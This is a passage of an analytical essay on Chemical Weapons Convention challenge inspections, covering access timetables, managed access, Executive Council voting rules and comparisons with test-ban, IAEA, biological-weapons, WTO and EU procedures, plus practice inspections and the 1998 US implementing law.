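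At the airport the inspectors present their mandate, the instructions for carrying out Arden's request. Belmar then has 24 hours to accept Arden's perimeter or propose an alternative. The alternative must enclose everything inside Arden's perimeter, so Belmar cannot use it to leave out the suspect building. It should also stay close to Arden's perimeter, for example by running a short, even distance outside it or keeping part of it in view.

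Belmar has to bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their landing, even if the two sides still disagree about the boundary. The inspectors may use positioning equipment and maps to check that they are in the right place. The two sides can then negotiate for up to 72 more hours. If they still disagree, the boundary Belmar proposed becomes final.

Belmar can therefore win this argument just by waiting, but the wider boundary only gains it some time and keeps the inspectors further from the buildings while they wait. Belmar must still give access inside Arden's original perimeter within 108 hours of the team's landing (36 hours for the journey plus 72 hours of talks).

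Inspectors would enter a site much sooner if Belmar had already declared it. At a weapons depot or a listed chemical plant, they would reach the boundary within 24 hours of landing and go in after a briefing of no more than three hours. The long timetable applies to undeclared sites, which are the main reason for having challenge inspections.

### What could leave in the meantime

Belmar learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands, and it need not record the traffic leaving the site until 12 hours after the landing. For a day, then, lorries can leave without anyone having to record them. For up to another day, until the inspectors reach the site, Belmar may do the recording itself, using logs, photographs or video. Asada calls this "utterly meaningless" if the state is trying to hide a violation.

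The inspectors take over when they arrive at the perimeter, filming and logging the vehicles that leave. They may go to any other part of the perimeter, with an escort, to look for more exits. They may also inspect departing vehicles, within limits that protect secrets, but they may not search people or the private cars in which staff go home. A chemist could therefore leave with a notebook or a small sample, but Belmar could not remove a production line that way.

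During the wait, the team may work in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary. It can sample air, soil and waste water, take wipe samples from surfaces and point instruments at the site. Asada thinks this could be particularly useful because it is difficult to make chemical weapons without releasing some trace of them.

Belmar has about 120 hours between the first notice of the location and the inspectors' entry. Asada quotes an arms control expert who thought this delay acceptable because modern equipment can find traces of chemical agents in a reaction vessel even after extensive cleaning. Asada concludes that the key issue is whether the inspectors can get to the vessel. That is reassuring if Arden is right and the building is a factory. But if Belmar only stores filled shells there, it can load them onto lorries on the first day, and sealed shells may leave no traces.

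### Managed access

Before the inspectors go in, Belmar briefs them on safety and the site's layout and gives them a scale map. It may also point out equipment, papers or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. The team then draws up a plan of the places it wants to see, and the two sides negotiate managed access to each one.

The treaty gives examples of how Belmar may protect its secrets. Staff can clear papers from the offices, log off the computers and cover displays or machines. In exceptional cases Belmar can insist that only individual inspectors, not the whole team, enter certain parts of the site. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a given number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms within a building, and show them only those. The inspectors may then miss the room that matters, as in the British trials at nuclear sites.

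Belmar can also limit the chemical tests. A full analysis of a sample might reveal a company's secret recipe, so Belmar may restrict the test to whether the sample contains chemicals on the treaty's three schedules or their breakdown products. Robert Mathews, a scientist who advised Australia's delegation, explains in *The First Review Conference of the CWC* that special software makes this possible by comparing the sample with a restricted database and showing only whether a relevant chemical is present.

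A yes-or-no test for scheduled chemicals protects industry well, but it would miss a banned weapon made from an unscheduled chemical, such as chlorine or a newly invented nerve agent. A negative result would mean only that the inspectors had found no scheduled chemicals in that sample.

In return for these protections, Belmar must make "every reasonable effort" to show the inspectors that any object or room it keeps them away from is not used for the suspected purpose. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Suppose the building contains a tall steel vessel under a tarpaulin, which Belmar says is a secret fuel tank. The inspectors could ask to see the pipes at its base or to wipe its outer surface. Belmar could refuse both, but it would then have to suggest something else that might settle the question.

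The inspectors also have a duty to begin with the least intrusive method that could work, investigate only the suspicion that Arden reported, and discard irrelevant material. They have 84 hours, which Tucker explains include nights and meals. If the count starts when Belmar opens the site on Sunday morning, it ends on Wednesday evening. That is probably enough time for one building, but it is short for the site in Tucker's scenario, a chemical complex of about 700 acres.

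How well managed access works depends on what the inspected state wants. An innocent government has good reason to show as much as it can. John Walker, a Foreign Office arms control official, told Tucker's workshop that Britain's practice inspections had found no building too sensitive for some form of access. A guilty government can use the same rules to delay the inspectors and keep them out of the one room that matters. The duty to make every reasonable effort does not guarantee that they will get into that room, but they can report that Belmar kept them out.

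### Constitutional limits

The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits access to protect private owners. Under Part X, Belmar must allow the greatest degree of access it can, "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on property rights or searches and seizures. The American constitution, for example, protects people and companies from unreasonable searches, so the government might need a warrant from a judge if a factory owner refused to let inspectors in. Japan's law, according to Asada, relies on fining owners who refuse, which leaves even more room for an inspection to fail.

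In general, a state cannot use its own constitution as an excuse for breaking a treaty. But this treaty makes an exception for constitutional requirements, so Asada concludes that a government that failed to obtain a warrant in time would not be in breach. The same paragraph of the treaty forbids a state to use the exception to conceal a violation. Asada doubts how much this will achieve. To prove that Belmar was misusing the exception, the inspectors would usually need to know what was in the building.

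The exception limits how much a state must show but gives it no right to refuse the inspection altogether. The 1998 act that implemented the treaty in the United States nevertheless lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security. Asada argues that a president who used this power would put the country in breach of the treaty.

### The report

The team must send the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its office. The Director-General passes it promptly to Arden, Belmar and the Council. Within 20 days of the inspection's end, Belmar sees a draft of the final report and can ask the staff to remove confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The staff should do so wherever possible, but they make the decision. The final report is due within 30 days.

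The final report covers what the inspectors found and how far Belmar cooperated. It goes to every state in the treaty, so they will all know if Belmar kept the inspectors out of a room. Dorn and Scott (1995), in *The Compliance Provisions in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, contrast this with routine inspections, whose reports normally stay with the agency's staff unless the Director-General finds a problem that the state cannot explain. The most detailed information from a challenge inspection also stays in The Hague, in an appendix that the staff keep under safeguards.

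After a routine inspection, an inspector who disagrees with colleagues may attach separate observations to the report. Dorn and Scott also noticed that the rules for challenge inspections contain no such provision, which they suspect was an oversight. It could matter because, in a case as political as this one, governments would want to know if the team was divided.

### Who decides what it means

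The Council must review the final report as soon as it receives it and address whether Belmar broke the treaty, whether Arden's request was within the treaty's scope, and whether Arden abused its right to request an inspection. Both countries may take part in the review. Trapp, citing the legal scholar Thilo Marauhn, writes that the inspectors and the Director-General have to relate the facts to Arden's suspicion, and the Council has to judge what those facts mean.

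The American delegation is partly responsible for the treaty's vagueness about who decides that a state has broken it. According to Dorn and Scott, the delegation insisted for almost all of the negotiations that no body should make such decisions, and gave way only in the last days, when nobody had the time or the will to rewrite the text. They believe the Council can make these decisions anyway, because it can ask a state to correct a violation and could hardly do so without first concluding that there was one.

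The three-quarters rule applies only to the decision to stop an inspection. To find that Belmar broke the treaty, the Council uses its ordinary rule for matters of substance, which requires at least 28 of its 41 members to vote in favour. An abstention, which helped Arden on the first day, therefore now helps Belmar. Article IX excludes both countries from the first decision but not from this one, so Belmar appears to keep its vote and needs only 13 other governments not to vote in favour to block the finding.

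Suppose the inspectors find traces of nerve agent in a drain, and Belmar blames a pesticide spill. In the Council, 22 governments are ready to declare a violation, five side with Belmar and 14 abstain. The Council can't reach a conclusion because the declaration is six votes short. If the members had divided the same way over whether to hold the inspection, it would have gone ahead easily.

Arden would still have gained something, because every government would have the report, could draw its own conclusions, and could act on its own if it believed Arden. But the OPCW would have no official position, and Belmar could say publicly that the agency had not found it guilty.

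If the Council did find a violation, it could ask Belmar to correct it and recommend further steps to the Conference of the States Parties. The Conference can suspend some of Belmar's rights and recommend collective measures, which Dorn and Scott take to include sanctions. It cannot oblige any government to impose them, and it cannot expel Belmar. These decisions also need a two-thirds majority, but only of the members present and voting.

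Arden also runs a risk, since the Council may decide that it abused its right to request an inspection and should pay part of the cost. That decision would take 28 votes too, so Arden, like Belmar, could avoid an adverse decision with the help of 13 friendly or undecided governments. If Arden lost the vote, this payment would be the only penalty listed in Article IX.

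## 1993 to 2016: how other organisations set the vote

Not all the other agreements that governments negotiated in the 1990s followed the CWC in using a vote to stop rather than a vote to start. The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 requires a vote to start an inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, needs such a vote if a state refuses a special inspection. A draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments abandoned in 2001, used both kinds of vote. Outside arms control, the World Trade Organization (WTO) has used a vote to stop for its dispute rulings since 1995, and the European Union introduced one in 2011 for fines on euro countries with excessive deficits.

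| Procedure | Who triggers it | Who votes | Votes needed | Timing | If the members are deadlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban inspection | Any member state | 51-member Executive Council, without the two states concerned | 30 to start | Vote within 96 hours | No inspection |
| IAEA special inspection | The agency's staff | 35-member Board of Governors, if the state refuses | Majority of those voting, to start | No deadline | No formal demand for access |
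| Biological weapons investigation (draft) | Any member state | 51-member Executive Council | Depends on the type of investigation | At least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives | Depends on the type of investigation |
| WTO dispute ruling | The government that complains | All members | Consensus to stop | 60 days, or 30 after an appeal | The ruling takes effect |
| EU deficit fine | The European Commission | Euro-area ministers, without the state concerned | Qualified majority to stop | 10 days | The Commission's recommendation takes effect |

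### Thirty votes for a test-ban inspection

The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) forbids every nuclear explosion, and its inspection rules resemble the CWC's in many respects. For example, any member can request an inspection, and the inspected state can protect its secrets. The main difference is that an inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour within 96 hours. Without them, the staff must stop preparing and drop the request.

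The Council has 51 seats. If both states concerned hold seats, the other 49 members decide, and any 20 of them can prevent the inspection by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. If the CWC's three-quarters rule applied to this Council, opponents would need 39 votes to stop an inspection, and it would go ahead if 11 of the 49 members did not vote to stop it.

The test-ban Council would have more information when it votes than the OPCW's Council does. A request must rest on data from the treaty's worldwide monitoring stations, which record earth tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles, or on technical information that states collect themselves, for example by satellite. A defector's story would not be enough. The Director-General must also immediately ask the accused state for an explanation. The state has up to 72 hours to reply, so the Council can read its answer before voting.

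The monitoring stations give the test-ban Council information of its own, which partly answers Molander's objection to the Chinese proposal of 1990, that a council without such information would fall back on politics. But governments are most likely to want an inspection when the readings are ambiguous, and Council members could then still easily decide on political grounds.

A four-day debate also does less harm to a nuclear inspection, because a government cannot remove the cavity left by an underground nuclear explosion, whereas it can empty a store of chemical shells overnight. Speed still matters because some evidence fades, including aftershocks and short-lived radioactive gases. The treaty requires inspectors to arrive within six days of the request.

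Once the inspectors are in the country, the voting rule changes. They send the Council a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all members (26) vote within 72 hours to end it. But the inspectors need 26 votes in favour to drill or to stay beyond the normal 60 days. Drilling could bring up radioactive debris from the explosion. A state that lost the first vote would therefore have another chance to stop inspectors from collecting the strongest evidence, and every abstention would help it.

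Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, if the inspectors recommend ending an inspection early, it ends unless two-thirds of the Executive Council's members vote against that. The negotiators chose a different default for each decision, depending on how intrusive the next step would be. Nobody knows how well this works, because the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and some of them never have.

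### North Korea refuses a special inspection

At the IAEA, the staff rather than a rival government start the process. Under the agency's standard agreement with members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), staff can seek a special inspection if the state's information and the results of routine inspections are not enough for them to do their job. They first consult the state, and need its agreement to go beyond the places they usually inspect. If it refuses, the Board of Governors can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to provide it without delay.

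In 1992 the staff analysed samples from routine inspections in North Korea and found that they did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had produced. American intelligence had also found two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste and that North Korea had tried to camouflage. Waste from these sites could help show how much plutonium the country had really made.

The IAEA first proposed that its officials visit informally. By its own account, it expected North Korea to find this more acceptable than a special inspection, which the agency had never used at an undeclared site. When the proposal failed, the agency told North Korea on 9 January 1993 that it needed information under the articles on special inspections. North Korea resisted but agreed to receive a delegation, which visited Pyongyang from 20 to 22 January and explained that the agency could not verify the country's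 declaration without samples from the two sites.

On 9 February the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, formally requested access to both. The Board of Governors backed him on 25 February and again on 18 March, according to a report that the United Nations circulated later that year. The Board found access essential and urgent, and told North Korea to respond "positively and without delay".

Between those two resolutions North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which no state had done before. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General on the Implementation of the Resolution* (1993), the Board noted on 1 April that North Korea had still not responded positively. The Board then reported to the Security Council that North Korea was breaking its agreement and that the agency could not verify what had happened to the nuclear material. In May the Security Council called on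 North Korea to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, but kept the inspectors out of the two sites.

In September 1993 a North Korean minister wrote to Blix, in a letter now in United Nations records, that the agency should not insist on inspection alone and that the nuclear issue was a political one created by the United States. By November North Korea was also refusing to let inspectors return to places they had visited routinely, Blix told reporters (Los Angeles Times, 1993). In 2002 the IAEA reported in *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* that it had still been unable to carry out the agreement in full since 1993.

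North Korea stopped the inspection, not the Board. It controlled the roads and the gates, and neither the agency nor the Security Council was prepared to force entry. Blix won the Board's support in just over two weeks and kept it, so a rule letting the inspection go ahead unless the Board voted to stop it would have saved little time. A challenge inspection has the same weakness, because a government willing to break the CWC by making nerve agent may also be willing to break it by closing its border to inspectors.

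Because of the request, every member of the IAEA learned that North Korea had refused to explain a specific discrepancy, and the Board could report this to the Security Council in a formal finding. But the request also left inspectors with less access at the end of the year than they had at the start. Any government thinking of requesting a challenge inspection would have to consider whether the accused state might respond by shutting out routine inspectors too.

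### A mixed rule for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add some, and for years they could not agree how an investigation should begin. One version of the voting rule in their working draft would have required three-quarters of an executive council to stop an investigation, as in the CWC, and another would have required the same majority to start one. On 30 March 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, presented a complete 210-page text with his own compromises.

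Tóth varied the voting rule by kind of investigation. Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* lists five kinds and the vote each would need.

| What the requesting state wants investigated | Where | When it would go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged use of biological weapons | Its own territory | Unless three-quarters vote to stop it |
| Suspicious outbreak of disease | Its own territory | Unless two-thirds vote to stop it |
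| Alleged use of biological weapons | Another state's territory | Unless a majority vote to stop it |
| Suspicious outbreak of disease | Another state's territory | Only if a majority vote for it |
| A suspect laboratory or factory | Another state's territory | Only if a majority vote for it |

A state that invites inspectors onto its own territory has little reason to use the request as a pretext for spying, so Tóth made such requests hard to stop. He made investigations on another state's territory easier to stop, especially those following a disease outbreak, because outbreaks usually have natural causes. An investigation of a suspect facility, the type closest to a challenge inspection, would have needed a vote to start. Tóth kept several of the CWC's other figures for these investigations, including 12 hours' notice, 108 hours to give access and 84 hours on site.

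How votes were counted mattered as much as the thresholds. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) explain in *The Composite Protocol Text* that the majorities in Tóth's text were counted only among members "present and voting". An abstention would therefore have helped neither side, whereas under the CWC it helps the requesting state. Where stopping an investigation required a three-quarters majority, 15 members could stop it if only 20 of the 51 council members voted.

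This almost removes the difference between the third and fourth rows of the table. If abstentions do not count and a simple majority decides, a vote to start and a vote to stop give the same result unless the vote is tied or never held. With 12 members in favour, 12 against and 27 abstaining, inspectors could investigate an alleged attack in another country but not an outbreak of disease there. If one member changed sides, either both investigations would go ahead or neither would. Tóth's text was therefore less of a compromise between the two rules than it looked.

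Pearson and colleagues defended the arrangement by arguing that an investigation would take place in all five cases if the council approved it. That is true of almost any voting rule, and it does not show how likely the council is to decide in a worried government's favour. Even after a favourable vote, the inspected state would have had the final say on how much the investigators saw, and could have refused to let them take samples at a suspect facility.

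These concessions did not satisfy the governments that wanted more control. Rissanen (2001), reporting from the talks in Geneva in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, wrote that China called the chairman's treatment of several subjects, including the decision to investigate, "one-sided". That decision was still one of six open issues in May. But support for the text grew. When the talks resumed in July, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part wanted to use it as the basis for a final agreement, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*.

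On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the meeting that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". According to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, he argued that it would do little to deter violators. Because the United States objected to the protocol's whole approach, its rejection is weak evidence about whether the mixed voting rule would have worked. The effort to strengthen the convention still depends on consensus. CBW Events, a project that follows the treaty, reported in 2026 that the great majority of delegations in the treaty's working group broadly supported a draft report, but Iran and Russia had raised objections.

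### The WTO's rulings and its missing judges

Of the five organisations, the WTO makes it hardest for members to stop a process by vote. Under its Dispute Settlement Understanding, a panel rules on a complaint, and the member governments must adopt the ruling within 60 days unless they decide by consensus not to. Consensus means that no member present objects, so the winner can prevent the ruling from being rejected by objecting alone. The same rule applies to setting up a panel, adopting the result of an appeal and allowing the winner to retaliate, for instance with tariffs. In 1992, some delegations had wanted this rule for challenge inspections.

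Under the earlier General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, members needed a consensus to adopt a ruling, so a government that had lost its case could block it. The WTO's founders reversed this rule, so that a ruling is adopted unless members reject it by consensus. Members have never done so, as the winning government would have to agree. Governments have used the system heavily, filing about 600 complaints by 2021.

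The founders of the World Trade Organization kept the old rule of consensus for one necessary step, the appointment of judges to the Appellate Body. A losing government can appeal to this body, which has seven seats and needs three judges to hear a case. Because appointments require consensus, a single government can keep a seat empty. The United States complained that the judges were exceeding their powers, and from 2017 it blocked every new appointment. By December 2019 only one judge remained, and that judge's term ended in November 2020.

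Members of the World Trade Organization cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending. The appeal court has no judges, so a government that loses can block the ruling indefinitely by appealing. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after the European Union won a case against Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports. The EU, China and some other members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the agreement does not cover disputes with governments that have not joined it.

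The voting rule for stopping a ruling stayed in place, but the United States still prevented rulings from taking effect by withholding its consent to appointments. It did not need to persuade anyone else to reject a ruling. Consent to appointments had seemed routine when the founders wrote the rules.

### Why Spain and Portugal paid nothing

The European Union has had rules against excessive government deficits since the 1990s, and for most of that time its finance ministers had to vote for each step against a country that broke the rules. In November 2003 the European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted to step up the procedure against France and Germany but could not get enough votes. Ministers had a reason to be lenient with each other, since their own countries might later face the same procedure.

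After the euro debt crisis, Regulation 1173/2011 required a vote to block a fine rather than to impose one. Ministers must first find that a country has taken no effective action to correct its deficit. The Commission then has 20 days to recommend a fine, normally 0.2 per cent of the country's annual economic output. The recommendation takes effect unless a qualified majority of the other euro-area ministers rejects it within ten days. A qualified majority depends on population as well as the number of governments, so a large number of small countries cannot form one alone.

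In July 2016 the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough. Spain's normal fine would have been about €2 billion. Both governments asked for leniency, which the regulation allows, and on 27 July the Commission recommended fines of zero. It cited the difficult economic conditions, both countries' reforms and their promises to comply. The ministers did not overturn the recommendation, and the zero fines took effect in August.

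The reverse rule had worked as written, but this time it protected a lenient recommendation from the Commission. A minister who wanted Spain to pay would have needed a qualified majority to change or reject it. By making it very hard for governments to spare each other a fine, the EU had also given the Commission most of the power to decide whether there would be one.

### What a vote to stop leaves undecided

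Both of the working votes to stop gave more power to whoever starts the procedure. The results differed because the WTO's complainants and the Commission had different reasons to use that power. A government that brings a trade complaint usually has exporters who are losing money, and it wants the ruling it has won. The Commission has to keep working with the governments it might fine, and a large penalty on a country with high unemployment could worsen both its economy and its politics. The voting rule could protect the Commission's decision from the ministers, but it did not remove these reasons to avoid penalties.

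Under the CWC, governments decide whether to request an inspection, and they have no duty to do so. A government that suspects a trading partner or a powerful neighbour may therefore be closer to the Commission's position than to an angry exporter's. Trade disputes are also an imperfect guide to arms control, because a government that loses one may have to change a tariff but does not have to open a military base to foreigners.

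The three-quarters rule also does not cover everything a challenge inspection needs. The OPCW needs trained inspectors and equipment years before anyone requests an inspection, and its members must approve the budget for them. Governments that could never collect the 31 votes to stop an inspection within twelve hours would have much longer to argue for spending the money elsewhere.

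## 1997 to 2012: practice inspections and accusations without a request

No government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first years, so countries could only learn how one might go by rehearsing it. Tucker lists eight countries that had held practice inspections by 2002: Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The OPCW took part in some of these inspections.

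Some difficulties were mundane. In Brazil, a few inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about three-quarters of what they heard. At a commercial chemical plant, the shift changed during the inspection and dozens of vehicles left at once. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and on large lorries carrying drums.

### Lessons from the British trials

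John Walker, a Foreign Office official, told the Washington workshop in 2002 that every building could allow some access, but that this took careful preparation. He advised hosts to be as open as possible wherever they had no secrets to protect, because it would make them more credible. He also advised them to find out answers they did not know instead of guessing. In some trials, however, staff seemed so helpful that the inspectors grew suspicious and felt their hosts were steering them.

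He advised inspectors, who have only 84 hours on site, to go straight to the places that worry them, check what the hosts say against the site's records and look for anything that does not fit. He also warned them against letting the use of equipment dominate the inspection.

The state requesting an inspection may send an observer, and one British practice inspection went badly because of this observer. The person playing the part had a list of secrets to collect and pursued them energetically, so the hosts confined him to a small room for the whole inspection. He then called a press conference and angrily accused them of hiding essential information. The workshop's experts concluded that a host should let the observer see enough to confirm that the inspectors had done a thorough job.

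The British trials are better evidence about honest hosts than dishonest ones, because British officials were looking for ways to protect military secrets and a government hiding nerve agent would have different aims. The trials in all eight countries also used teams of only about ten people, which would be too few for a large chemical works.

### Thirty inspectors at a 700-acre plant

At the workshop, held from 29 to 31 May 2002, 28 experts from eight countries discussed a larger inspection off the record. Thomas Cataldo of the American Defense Department had written the fictional scenario, in which the United States requested an inspection of a state-owned complex with about 50 buildings and 600 workers.

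The OPCW had no budget line for challenge inspections, so sending 30 people abroad would use up funds meant for routine visits and reduce the number of declared plants it could visit that year. In the scenario, the agency is already so short of money that most of its 200 inspectors have no routine inspections to carry out, which leaves them free to travel. The experts thought that members would have to find the money or set up a contingency fund in advance.

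The OPCW also had no aircraft. Officials had considered buying some or chartering planes from the UN World Food Programme, but both cost too much. A charter would also need visas for its crew and permission to fly over other countries. The agency therefore planned to use scheduled flights. If there were too few seats, the experts advised sending a small advance team, with one person for each gate of the site and one extra.

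In the scenario, four inspectors fly ahead and the other 26 follow a day later. The hosts keep the first four near the airport, as the treaty allows, until everyone has arrived and officials have examined the equipment. Sending the four ahead therefore does not let the inspectors start watching the gates any earlier. But the hosts accept that the 108-hour limit for giving access began when the first four landed, so the whole team gets inside about a day sooner.

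A team of 30 people would have only about ten at work on the site at any moment, because the experts expected each inspector to spend eight hours a day inspecting, eight writing up the results and eight resting. Three or four groups of two or three people would also have to guard the gates and the buildings that the team planned to enter later. If these guards came from the same shift, they could take up most of it, leaving a few inspectors to cover 50 buildings in three and a half days. The OPCW could not hire outside specialists for the team. It had few interpreters who knew technical vocabulary, and it did not recruit experts in examining computers.

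Laboratory work would be slow as well. According to Tucker, the OPCW's staff estimated that a team could analyse at most seven samples on site: two of soil or surface wipes, two or three liquids, and one or two of waste water. The team would need four to six hours to set up and test the equipment. To be confident of having results before they left, the inspectors would have to take their samples within the first 36 hours, at least 48 hours before the end, so they would be choosing where to sample before they knew the site well.

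The fictional hosts make the inspection harder while claiming to help. They send the workers home, supposedly to give the inspectors freer access, but this leaves only one manager on the site, and nobody can find some of the keys. In a research building, they let the inspectors enter five of the 15 rooms, chosen at random, and all five are empty. On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area, but the hosts refuse to open it because it was not selected in the draw.

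If a single room held the evidence, a random draw like this would miss it two times out of three. Some of the experts thought the team should not have agreed to it. Random selection works best for buildings that look alike and serve the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. Several experts would have preferred to let the inspectors walk through the building with every door open and then choose five rooms to examine closely. This would have burdened an innocent host only slightly more than the draw did, but a guilty host would have found it much harder to accept.

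The scenario ends with several questions unresolved and no sign of the most closely controlled chemicals in the samples. The accused government calls the request frivolous and abusive, and demands compensation for lost profits and bad publicity. The organisers, who knew the treaty well, wrote this ending themselves, so it shows how much they thought a determined host could get away with. It is not evidence of how often a real inspection would fail.

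### How much evidence to reveal

The experts agreed that a government could request an inspection with much less than conclusive evidence and need not reveal its sources. They expected secrets shown to the Executive Council to leak, since its members generally report what they hear to their capitals. A careful government would therefore rely as far as it could on press reports and other public material, and brief its closest allies privately beforehand.

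A request can be vague enough to protect an informant and still survive the Council's vote, but inspectors need precise information to search a large site, so someone must later tell them which building to look at. The requesting government's observer could do this in confidence. However, the inspected state may turn the observer away, or admit him and restrict his contact with the team leader. Inspectors would then depend on whatever the requesting government was willing to send them by other means.

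Tucker reports that the participants would have liked one or two challenge inspections a year. By 2002 the OPCW had carried out hundreds of routine inspections but no challenge inspections, and they thought the procedure could no longer be called a normal part of the system. They asked whether a government should request a challenge inspection just to test the procedure. Some wanted to lower the political and evidentiary hurdles, though they expected many members to object.

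### Accusations against Iran, Sudan and the United States

Some governments made their suspicions public in these years. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty, which Iran denied. Cuba accused the United States of breaking it at the naval base at Guantánamo Bay. Neither accuser requested an inspection.

On 24 January 2002 John Bolton, the American under secretary of state for arms control, defended challenge inspections in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. He said that one might in some cases be the best way to resolve a concern, and rejected the view that requesting one was an abuse of political power. He called such inspections a "flexible and indispensable tool", as long as governments used them judiciously and were realistic about what the inspections could achieve.

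The American charges became more specific the following year, at the treaty's first review conference, held in The Hague from 28 April to 9 May 2003. The American delegation said it believed Iran had stockpiled blister, blood and choking agents and made some nerve agents. It also named Sudan as a country of concern. Iran used its right of reply to deny the charge and to accuse the United States of violating the treaty, partly through the law Congress had passed to implement it. Asada describes the exchange in his chapter of Thakur and Haru (2006), *The Chemical Weapons Convention*.

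The United States could probably have got an inspection of Iran through the Council. According to Tucker's membership list for July 2002, both countries held seats, so the nine other members of the Western group could, by abstaining, have prevented the Council from stopping the inspection. American officials would not have needed to win over any members from Africa, Asia or Latin America.

Some governments were raising their concerns in private. In its final report, issued by the OPCW, the conference noted that members had used bilateral consultations to clarify doubts and called these valuable, but it did not name the countries. It also noted that the Council had received no clarification requests since the treaty took effect. Governments had therefore gone six years without using either the challenge inspection or the milder formal procedure they could have tried first, relying instead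 on private talks and public accusations.

Private talks let an accuser protect its sources and avoid a diplomatic crisis, and they may even solve the problem. But other members learn little from them, and if they later hear the same accusation in a conference speech, they have no inspectors' report to check it against. Bolton had recommended challenge inspections partly because they could establish facts, but his government was asking other members to judge its accusation against Iran without one.

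### Was a challenge inspection a last resort?

By the time of the conference, members had been arguing for years about how readily a state should use the procedure. Several set out their positions in the OPCW's magazine in May 2000. Britain wanted regular use wherever there were serious concerns, and hoped to make challenge inspections more routine in the long run. It argued that cheating would become riskier and more expensive if governments expected reasonably frequent inspections. At the review conference, the European Union similarly argued that the procedure could deter violations only if a state could request an inspection, and have it carried out, at any time.

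India objected to making challenge inspections routine. It compared an inspection to entering someone else's house, which nobody should treat as a "casual, routine, repetitive activity", and warned that members had not fully dealt with the potential for abuse. China held that a state should try clarification first and keep a challenge inspection as a last resort, a view Asada attributes to developing countries more generally.

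Both sides relied on the second paragraph of Article IX, under which states "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to settle their doubts through consultations. However, this is "without prejudice" to the right to request a challenge inspection.

The Convention's text does not support the claim that consultations are a legal precondition. Tucker points out that the first paragraph uses the binding "shall" for consulting about problems, while the second uses only "should" for consulting before requesting an inspection. The words "whenever possible" also leave room for urgent cases. For example, if a government learns that its neighbour is about to move a hidden stockpile, consulting first would give the neighbour time to move it. Asada concludes that the developed countries had the better legal argument.

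He also grants the other side some legitimacy, and the text partly supports it. The word "first" sets an order that states should normally follow, and "every effort" is a strong phrase. A government that ignored it over a minor discrepancy would be acting against the spirit of the article even if it broke no rule. But "last resort" implies that a state must exhaust every other procedure, including a special session of the Council or the Conference, before it asks for inspectors, and nothing in the paragraph requires that.

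The political objection was probably stronger than the legal one. The workshop's experts had warned that many countries would regard a request without prior talks as a "slap in the face". They suggested that governments consult over minor concerns and go directly to a challenge inspection over serious ones, such as the production of chemical weapons. This is sensible, but the accused government may disagree about which category its case falls into. Its friends on the Council could also argue that a request made without consultations was abusive. The wording of Article IX makes that argument weak, but the Council would have only hours to consider it.

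The conference did not choose between the two positions. According to the OPCW, the conference repeated the disputed sentence almost word for word in its final report, confirmed every member's right to request an inspection, and called on members to avoid unfounded or abusive requests. It acknowledged that several issues about challenge inspections remained open and asked the Council to resolve them quickly. It also encouraged members to support more practice inspections, and asked the OPCW's staff to stay ready for a real one and report any problems.

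### Proposals for a less hostile inspection

In 2000, South Africa had offered a way around the dispute. It expected states to make little use of challenge inspections and suggested a new, purely technical kind, somewhere between a routine visit and a challenge. Its delegate explained that a state requesting a challenge inspection signals that it is fairly sure the other state is cheating, while a state requesting the new kind would signal only that it was unsure what was going on and wanted to clear the matter up.

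Britain had proposed something similar in 1989, while governments were still negotiating the treaty. Under its proposal, any member could have requested an "ad hoc inspection" of a civil or military site, without accusing the other state of anything, to check for activities that were banned or should have been declared. Developing countries thought this too close to a challenge inspection and did not want more visits to their factories. Asada saw the same obstacle to reviving the idea, because members already had to receive industry inspections every year and would want something in return for accepting more.

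He suggested that a state request a challenge inspection of a friendly country to make later requests easier. He admitted that this would be irregular, but thought it could still fall within the treaty if the request concerned a genuine question about compliance, however technical. No government tried it. Such an inspection would have tested the OPCW's budget, travel arrangements and staffing under real conditions, but it would have shown little about how a hostile host behaves. Opponents could also fairly have called the request frivolous if the question was too obviously a pretext.

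### The American law of 1998

Iran's complaint about American legislation had some basis. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which Congress passed in October 1998, limits inspections in ways that the treaty does not. Its text is in the U.S. Code under *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*.

The first limit is that an American property owner may refuse consent to an inspection "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then ask a judge for a warrant. This is close to a formality for a routine inspection, because the judge must promptly issue the warrant if an official swears that, among other things, the plant is one that has to report to the government and the OPCW selected it properly. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, for which the government must show "probable cause", meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the search will uncover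 evidence of a crime.

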